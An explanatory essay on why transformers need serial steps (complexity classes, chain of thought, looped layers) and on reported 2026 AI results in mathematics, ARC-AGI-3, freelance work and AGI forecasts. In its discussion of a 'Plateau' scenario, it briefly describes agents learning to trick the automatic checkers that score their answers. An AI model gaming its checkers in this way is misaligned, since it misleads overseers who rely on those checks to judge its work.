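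Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this "parallelism tradeoff" applies to any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer. They also say the restriction could help if having fewer possible computations to choose from makes learning easier, but they have no evidence for this.

If TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer can, in one pass, solve every set of linear equations or check every sentence against every grammar. These results apply only to large enough inputs and exact answers, so a transformer may still solve all the cases that people care about. The results also don't cover a model that reads its own output.

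Real models round their numbers to a fixed length, which restricts a single pass further. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a single pass can then solve only problems in AC0. Unlike the other separations, the one between AC0 and TC0 is proven, and no AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. One common number format, BF16, can't represent 257, because its values go up in twos just above 256. A model that uses BF16 can't give 257 tokens exactly equal weight, which would be an obvious way to count them.

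### Following eight shuffles

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and we shuffle them eight times. The shuffle 23451 means "take the second object, then the third, fourth, fifth and first". The step-by-step method updates the row after each shuffle.

| Step | Shuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABCDE |
| 1 | 21345 | BACDE |
| 2 | 23451 | ACDEB |
| 3 | 13254 | ADCBE |
| 4 | 54321 | EBCDA |
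| 5 | 31245 | CEBDA |
| 6 | 12453 | CEDAB |
| 7 | 21354 | ECDBA |
| 8 | 51234 | AECDB |

Each step is easy, but there are as many steps as shuffles. A parallel method first combines neighbouring shuffles into single ones. For example, 21345 followed by 23451 has the same effect as 13452.

| Round | Shuffles left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13452, 45231, 31452, 42135 |
| 2 | 52341, 51342 |
| 3 | 15342 |

Applying 15342 to ABCDE gives AECDB, the same answer as before. This method takes three rounds for eight shuffles, ten for 1,024 and twenty for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of shuffles, but a single pass has a fixed number of layers.

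Another option is to look the answer up in a table. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so a table covering every list of eight shuffles would need 120⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁶, entries. Each shuffle added to the list makes the table 120 times larger.

With two objects there is a shortcut, because all that matters is whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a TC0 circuit can count them all at once. Three and four objects have similar but more complicated shortcuts. For five objects, such a shortcut would make TC0 and NC1 the same class.

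This example, though popular with theorists, doesn't show a serious practical limit. Even if each round of combining took two layers, the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 would be enough for 24 rounds, or about 17 million shuffles, far more than fit in its input. The limit matters more for problems whose steps nobody knows how to combine, because 48 layers might then be enough for only a few dozen steps.

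### Why writing out the steps helps

A model that uses chain of thought, meaning it writes out its working, can produce the first table instead of the second. To write each row, it only has to find the previous row and the next shuffle, which a few layers can do. It then reads the new row as input, so the next step starts again at the first layer.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, if it writes out T steps. The transformer writes the output of one gate at each step. For example, suppose a circuit computes "b and not a", where a is 0 and b is 1. The model first writes 1 for "not a". It then uses that value and b to write 1 for the AND gate. The numbers that encode each position in the text also store the type of the next gate and where to find its inputs.

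The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them. It also allows a different set of weights for each input length, because longer inputs need a different circuit.

The written steps help only if they carry information. When earlier researchers had a model write a row of dots before answering, it did no better than when it answered immediately. The theory explains this, because dots give the model extra text to read but don't pass on any intermediate results.

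A few written steps don't help much either. If the model writes ten binary digits, there are only 1,024 possible texts, so a parallel circuit could check all of them at once, find the one the model would have written, and read off the answer. A thousand digits would give about 10³⁰¹ possible texts, far too many to check this way.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a model's abilities depend on the number of steps it takes. The paper's positive results require a slight change to the standard transformer.

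| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | At most a little more, and only problems that need very little working memory |
| About n | 1,000 | Imitate any machine with a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks five shuffled objects |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
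| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P |

With the number of steps in the last row, a transformer is as capable as an ordinary computer on problems with fast solutions, but it could take a very long time to answer. At 48 tokens a second, the speed limit for one user in the earlier H100 example, a million tokens take almost six hours. For an input of length 1,000, n³ steps would require a billion tokens and take about eight months.

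### Testing the theory on small models

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. They varied the number of layers and gave each model up to a million batches of 64 new examples. They compared three ways of training:

- In the first, the model learned to give only the answer.
- In the second, it also learned to predict the intermediate results, but couldn't read them back before answering.
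- In the third, it wrote the intermediate results and read them back.

The second method is a useful control, because it provides the same extra information in training without adding any steps in sequence.

One task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 7. This is easy to do in parallel, and models with few layers could do it on lists of moderate length when they were also trained to predict the intermediate results. Writing out those results still helped a lot on long lists.

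On shuffles of five objects, the models that didn't write out steps were right about 20% of the time in most tests, no better than picking a number from 1 to 5 at random. Only the models that wrote out every intermediate row did well.

The third task was to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime p. Starting from 3 with p = 101, the results are 9, 81, 97, 16 and 54. Models that wrote out each result could do this even with a single layer, while the others had difficulty.

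Cryptographers use a version of repeated squaring that they believe nobody can speed up with extra processors. But that version divides by a product of two large secret primes, and the experiment used single primes below 1,000. There are 168 such primes, so for any given number of squarings there are only about 168,000 combinations of prime and starting number, and a table could store all the answers. The failures therefore show that the models didn't learn a method, but they don't show that a single pass could never contain one.

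The last task was the circuit value problem on randomly generated circuits. Writing out the value of each gate again led to much better results, especially with few layers.

These experiments support the theory, but the researchers gave the models correct intermediate steps to learn from. Someone training a model to prove theorems often doesn't know which steps it should write, so they have to reward it for reaching a correct answer instead.

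### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI as a whole. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that, for many important problems, more parallel computation isn't enough and progress requires more steps in sequence. In an easy Sudoku, for example, a solver can fill in many squares independently, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so extra helpers don't save much time even if the total amount of work is the same.

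A simple example is Rule 110, which colours rows of black and white cells. Eight fixed rules determine each cell's colour from three cells in the row above. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row, so a general shortcut for predicting it would give a shortcut for every problem in P.

Parallel machines can still speed up an "inherently serial" problem. Finding the colour of one cell after 1,000 rows may require about a million cell updates. A single processor would do them one by one, but 2,000 processors could update a whole row at a time and finish in 1,000 rounds. Rule 110 counts as serial only because the number of rounds still grows with the number of rows.

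Other examples are closer to practical AI. Billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can, in theory, carry out any computation, so no parallel method can predict all such systems quickly unless TC equals P. A video prediction model has a similar problem if it loses track of a ball behind a screen, because it then has to compute every collision since the ball was last visible. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why generated videos often break the laws of physics.

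They also prove a theorem about an artificial task in which a player must choose the better of two circuits. Again assuming that TC is smaller than P, any rule that can be computed in parallel will sometimes earn only a tiny fraction of the best possible reward. The task was designed to be hard, so we can infer little from the theorem about ordinary decisions. A more practical result is that, in experiments with a simulated humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096, even though it had about a hundredth as many weights between its layers.

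Liu and colleagues also include mathematical questions, since a solution often consists of calculations that depend on earlier ones. The general version of this problem is P-complete. But a school problem may need only five or ten calculations in a row, which could fit within the layers of a large model, so the argument is more convincing for long proofs.

The paper acknowledges that a problem can be serial in the worst case even though a parallel method solves most cases that come up in practice. It also notes that an approximate answer may be good enough and take far fewer steps. Neither point makes the hypothesis false, but they mean that researchers have to test each kind of task to find out how many steps it needs.

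### Do diffusion models reason in steps?

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little at a time. Although each step works on the result of the last, Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the steps add no more than a fixed amount of serial depth. If one denoising step is in TC0, any problem the model can solve is also in TC0, no matter how many steps it takes.

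The proof relies on an earlier result about how quickly diffusion models approach the right distribution of outputs. If the denoiser is accurate, some fixed number of steps is enough to make the correct answer more likely than not. A circuit can then run many copies in parallel and take a majority vote. If each copy is right 60% of the time, the chance that a vote of 1,000 copies goes wrong is at most about two in a billion. (The proof shows that good random choices for these copies exist, but not how to find them.)

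Practical results are consistent with this. According to Liu and colleagues, image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and diffusion language models do about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

The theorem assumes that the variety of possible outputs doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so it may not apply to a diffusion model that writes longer reasoning for harder questions. It also assumes that the network is an accurate denoiser. A network trained for another purpose could in principle use the same loop to carry out any computation.

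### Are circuits just lookup tables?

In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related complaint about "large feedforward circuits", which pass information from input to output without looping back. He argues that these circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, so they become "a glorified lookup table" that needs huge amounts of data and still has gaps. As an example, he says that ordinary people can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

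This is a fair description of circuits that are too shallow. The table of shuffles grows 120-fold with each extra shuffle, and no amount of training data would fill it. But a circuit with enough depth can do the same calculations as a program instead of storing a table. Li and colleagues note that a program that runs for T steps can be turned into a circuit with about T × log T gates. For a million steps, that is about 20 million gates, up to a constant factor, which is large but not impossibly so.

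In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by surrounding stones that formed a loop. Pelrine had learned the tactic from another program, which searched for weaknesses over more than a million games. A player has to follow a chain of connected stones to see that such a loop is in danger, so the losing program may have failed partly because it computes too few steps in sequence. But nobody has established this, and a gap in its training games could also explain the losses.

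Russell's criticism also applies less to today's language models than to a single pass through a network. Each pass is a feedforward circuit, but a model that uses its own intermediate steps as input to later passes has a loop.

### Loops inside the model

Chain of thought forces a model to turn its intermediate results into words. A designer can avoid this by running the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that, for an input of n tokens, repeating layers about log n times lets a transformer solve problems beyond TC0, if the usual assumptions hold. For a million tokens, about 20 repeats would be enough to combine a million shuffles by repeatedly merging pairs.

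Researchers have built models like this. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat a block of layers more times on harder questions. The same year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only about 5 million parameters to repeatedly improve its answer to a puzzle, and it solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus. The network can only solve Sudokus, but it is a good example of depth making up for size.

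Some designs that seem to loop add no depth. State-space models, such as Mamba, update a memory after each token, like a recurrent network, but the updates are regular enough that a parallel machine can compute the result without going through the tokens in order. You can find the final balance of a savings account with a fixed interest rate in a similar way, by working out what each deposit will grow to and adding up the results. This makes the models fast to train, but it restricts a single pass to TC0, as in a transformer.

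Loops have two drawbacks. Liu and colleagues point out that recurrent and very deep networks are harder to train, because small changes can grow or die away over many steps. And if a model reasons inside repeated layers, people can't read that reasoning as they can read a chain of thought.

### How to combine width and depth

Reasoning therefore needs sequential computation, so working sequentially is not a defect of old computers. People seem to combine sequential computation with parallel recognition, and the useful question for AI developers is how much of each to use.

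Liu and colleagues cite a comparison on mathematics tests in which models did consistently better when they wrote one long chain of reasoning than when they used the same number of tokens to write several short chains and took the most common answer. A vote can't help if every chain is too short to reach the solution, or if the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

Parallel attempts are more useful when a computer can check the answers, as it can with proofs in Lean. Suppose a problem needs at least 5,000 tokens of dependent steps, and each attempt of at least that length has a 1% chance of success. A developer can generate a million tokens in total, and each attempt runs on its own chip at 48 tokens a second.

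| How the tokens are divided | Time | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chains of 1,000 | 21 seconds | 0% |
| 100 chains of 10,000 | 3.5 minutes | 63% |
| One chain of 1,000,000, making 100 attempts in turn | 5.8 hours | 63% or more |

The long chain may do better than 63% because later attempts can use information from failed ones, but it takes 100 times as long as the second option.

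Once a model is spread over enough chips, adding more of the same kind doesn't make a single chain much faster. Liu and colleagues therefore call for chips, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized one, with higher clock speeds and less data movement. Clock speeds have barely risen in twenty years, so most of the gain would probably have to come from moving data faster. If a chip produced a token every millisecond, the million-token chain would take 17 minutes instead of 5.8 hours.

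## How close have systems on conventional hardware come to human ability?

AI systems on conventional hardware have solved problems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. But they still do worse than professionals on most freelance projects, and they need far more examples than people do to learn a language.

### The chips behind the leading models

The leading models of 2026 run on GPUs and similar AI chips. OpenAI relies mainly on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google on its own TPUs, and Anthropic on a mix of GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. These chips are all conventional hardware, but they are sequential only in the loose sense.

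Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models using many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Two famous problems in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. For example, a standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error at a million is less than about 550, and it gives similar limits for numbers so large that no one could count the primes below them.

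In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had proved a new, related result while trying. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof found with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

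The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in the few weeks since. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how people checked it anyway. Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the one in the library, not a weaker statement that looks similar. Several checking programs, written in different languages, then found every step valid. Two of these programs come with a proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false result.

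Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof well. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. A shortened version of the Lean code, posted five days after the original, has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so most of the first proof was apparently unnecessary.

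Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. This result is hard to reconcile with a ceiling far below human intelligence. Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and holds conversations, unlike chess programs, which beat every grandmaster without being generally intelligent.

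The other famous problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. A much simpler equation shows how blowup can happen. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its square. It reaches 2 after half a second, 10 after 0.9 seconds and 100 after 0.99 seconds, and it passes every finite value before the first second is over.

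On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. It is therefore unclear how much of the central idea came from the agents.

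The speed came largely from parallelism. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours. So the result shows that AI systems can solve such a problem, but not that they do it with less work than people.

Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a developer can run thousands of agents on a problem and keep the one proof that passes a computer's check. This is harder to do with a business plan or a novel.

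### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games, tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar situation for itself. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions. The player is not told the rules, what the shapes mean or how to win, and so has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

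The organisers score each level by comparing the number of actions the player took with the number taken by people who were seeing the game for the first time. To get 100%, a system has to complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. A system that solves a level but wastes many moves scores badly, so a system with a score near zero may have solved more levels than its score suggests.

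| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test, and the November figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

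In the official setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with these two settings switched on. No leading model had solved anything past the first level of that game in the official setup.

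The model was the same in both cases, so its failures in that game came from how people were running it. Anyone who saw only the official scores might have concluded that such models couldn't learn the game.

The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same software. The adapted setup is closer to the human conditions, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. It is also the better guide to what conventional hardware can do, since the extra software runs on ordinary chips too.

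GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, though its run in the adapted setup cost about $19,000. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, called the system impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) adds that success on the test does not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

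This is a reasonable worry, because the games are small and each has a definite solution. ARC Prize also requires much more than a good score for AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. According to Faisal, the organisation is now developing a fourth test that will require players to create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

Some strong results need only one chip. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 contest, using a single GPU for nine hours. The system uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed by removing some of them and storing most of the rest in three bits each. At three bits each, 176 billion parameters take up 66 gigabytes, compared with 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits.

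If that GPU averaged 10¹⁴ operations a second, a strictly sequential core doing 10¹⁰ would take 10,000 times as long, or about ten years, to complete the same run. It would make the same moves if the games paused while it computed each one.

A program by Case and Danger comes closer to showing what a single core can do in a reasonable time. It attempts puzzles from the earlier ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that the program scored 13.33% on the public puzzles without any neural network. The program searches for short rules that explain the examples and takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, so one core could attempt about 240 puzzles in two hours.

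Case and Danger's program scored far below the best entry in the 2026 contest, which scored 91.25%, and they had given it some built-in knowledge of what kinds of pattern to look for. But OpenAI's o3, a leading model of its time, scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Evaluators compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and count how often it is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

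The best system did worse than the professional on about 59% of the projects. The gap in ability is probably somewhat smaller than that suggests, because even a second, equally skilled professional would score below 100% on the same projects. Evaluators would sometimes prefer the first professional's work.

AI performance depends heavily on how a task is defined. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes another test from late 2025, which covered precisely specified computer tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders rated the leading AI system's work as equal to or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. At about the same time, the best agent scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. The tests differ in several ways, but agents seem to have had the most trouble with the freelance projects because they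 are longer and leave more for the worker to figure out.

### Research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed, without help, research tasks that the company's staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to an estimated 46% in October. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

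These percentages are hard to compare with human ability because the staff choose which tasks to give the agents. The percentages understate progress if staff assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate what agents can do if staff don't assign tasks they expect agents to fail.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that AI has sped up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times overall, and possibly as much as 3 (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). By Amdahl's law, if AI did its share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a 1.9-fold speed-up would mean that the rest took 1/1.9, or 53%, of the original time. AI that was superhuman at half of a researcher's job might therefore only double the pace of research.

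Judgement seems to be one of these systems' weaker abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which biologists and other specialists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. In one group, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

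An experienced scientist would be less likely to make these mistakes. They matter more in research than in a game, because research has no on-screen score to help correct them.

### Physical work

People also remain better at most physical work. Hobbs and colleagues list physical tasks among the areas where AI systems lagged in 2025, along with continual learning, creativity and social interaction. In their most optimistic scenario for 2030, robots still mostly lag behind people in jobs they weren't specifically designed for.

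Language models have become fairly good at the planning part. In a preview of Artificial Analysis's test of how well models understand, plan and act in the real world, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. These scores aren't percentages of human ability, and Artificial Analysis is still adding harder tasks.

A robot can fail at a physical task because its fingers are clumsy or its sensors are poor, even if its computer is adequate. One way to separate these causes is to have a person control the same robot remotely. If the person can fold laundry with it and the robot's own program can't, the problem is in the program. People can do many household jobs this way that robots don't yet do reliably by themselves, so better motors alone wouldn't make robots as capable as people at these jobs.

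Hardware speed may limit what robots can do. A model that takes several seconds to respond can plan a meal but can't catch a falling glass. Engineers usually give the robot a small, fast network for movement and a larger one for planning, much as people catch a glass without deliberating.

### Learning from few examples

A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see and touch things and can ask questions, but few researchers think this explains the whole difference.

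Vakde calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, and in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on only about a thousand ARC-type puzzles. After an hour and a half of training on a gaming GPU, it solved 44% of the puzzles in the first ARC test but only 7% of those in the second. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the second test's public leaderboard by the end of 2026. Large language models do much better on these puzzles, but only after training on an enormous amount of other material.

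Once trained, a large model can learn new things quickly. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed. But this kind of learning usually lasts only as long as the model has its notes, whereas a person who has practised a game for a month can play without rereading any. In Frieder's system, the parameters don't change as the agent learns a game, so the agent writes confirmed rules and useful scripts to files and rereads them later.

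The number of examples a system needs depends on its learning method, not on the chip, so the same method would need just as many on a brain-like chip. New chips might encourage researchers to try different methods, but a better method would also work on GPUs, perhaps more slowly.

### Could hardware explain the remaining gaps?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about 16-fold in 13 months, and the rate at which OpenAI's agents completed research tasks doubled in seven months. Chips improved during this time, but they were still GPUs and similar designs. These gains suggest that conventional chips didn't cause the gaps, because if they had, one would expect progress to stall until somebody built a different kind of machine.

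This doesn't prove that every gap will close. Scores often rise quickly on easier tasks and slowly on the hardest ones. AI systems could plausibly come to complete 80% of freelance projects but keep failing at those that depend on taste or on knowing a client well. But that ceiling would be close to human level, and its most likely causes would be the training data and the programs rather than the hardware.

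Matching people on every test also wouldn't make the systems human-like. A human mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could explain the main ideas to colleagues, would have learned mathematics from a few hundred books, and would recognise a trivial variation on old work in their field. Current systems differ from people in at least some of these ways. They combine abilities that rarely occur together in a person, so it is risky to infer from one impressive result that they can do everything a person who achieved it could do.

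### The expectation of a plateau

A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) drew responses from 475 AI researchers. About 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Live Science reported that some respondents thought benchmark scores had levelled off and pointed out that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few months later, and scores on the harder tests have risen a great deal since.

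The 76% could still be right, because they were asked about scaling, and much of the recent progress has come from other changes, such as training models on tasks with checkable answers, letting them write out long chains of thought and running many agents together. Whether these count as "current approaches" is partly a matter of definition. The question was also about methods rather than computers, so a researcher who thinks that AGI needs a new learning algorithm may still expect it to run on GPUs.

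In a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 to describe four types of scenario.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
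| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on computers that take people up to a month, with general directions from people |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks |

They considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities. The first describes capabilities staying roughly where they were in 2025, which no longer fits the facts. Progress could still stall in 2027, but at a much higher level of capability.

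One argument for a plateau is that AI systems mostly memorise examples and fill in the spaces between them, so their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers dispute this. The results of 2026 make the argument less convincing. No system could have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, and ARC Prize tests models on unpublished games. Both results could still involve a lot of recombining known ideas, but most human research does too.

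The "Plateau" scenario in *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives a more detailed account of how progress might end. In it, companies use up the good text on the internet, and artificial data proves an expensive and poor substitute. Agents lose track during long tasks. Investors lose patience and stop funding new data centres. By late 2026 progress has largely levelled off, even though the largest public models of mid-2026 took well over 10²⁷ operations to train.

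GPT-6 Astra did far better than the scenario's struggling agents, even though its record training run used less computation than the scenario assumed. Also contrary to the scenario, companies were still paying for runs of that size in 2026.

The scenario's account of training has held up better. In it, developers train agents with programs that check their answers automatically. This works well for mathematics and code but poorly elsewhere, and agents learn to trick the checkers. The results of 2026 are also strongest where a computer can verify the answer. This could become a lasting limit if nobody finds a good way to train systems on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is some evidence against this, since human evaluators judge that work.

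None of the four assumptions behind CFG's scenario involves a limit on what conventional computers can do. Dettmers bases his forecast that scaling will soon end on hardware, but only on its cost and physical limits.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Some of the people building these systems expect human-level AI within a few years. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The next month, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used this term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Google develops its models on TPUs, so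 both presumably expect conventional hardware to be enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel estimated when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, answered 2047.

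Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. A system could do what a typical person can do and still be worse than a top lawyer or therapist. The word "every" also makes a large difference. Suppose there were 100 occupations, and AI had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each by a certain date. If the chances were independent, the probability of meeting it in all of them by then would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real occupations share many skills, so the effect would be weaker, but a single difficult occupation could still delay the milestone by years.

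The panel also answered in April and May, before the results on ARC-AGI-3 and the two mathematical problems, so its members might give earlier dates now. Hassabis and Legg know more about unreleased models, but they work for a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon. Their forecasts deserve some weight, but probably less than their confidence suggests.

Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI that would be harder to dismiss than a benchmark. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. They would have to keep every later idea out of the training data. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models learn from, so the system would have to invent a new theory after learning from far fewer examples than today's models need.
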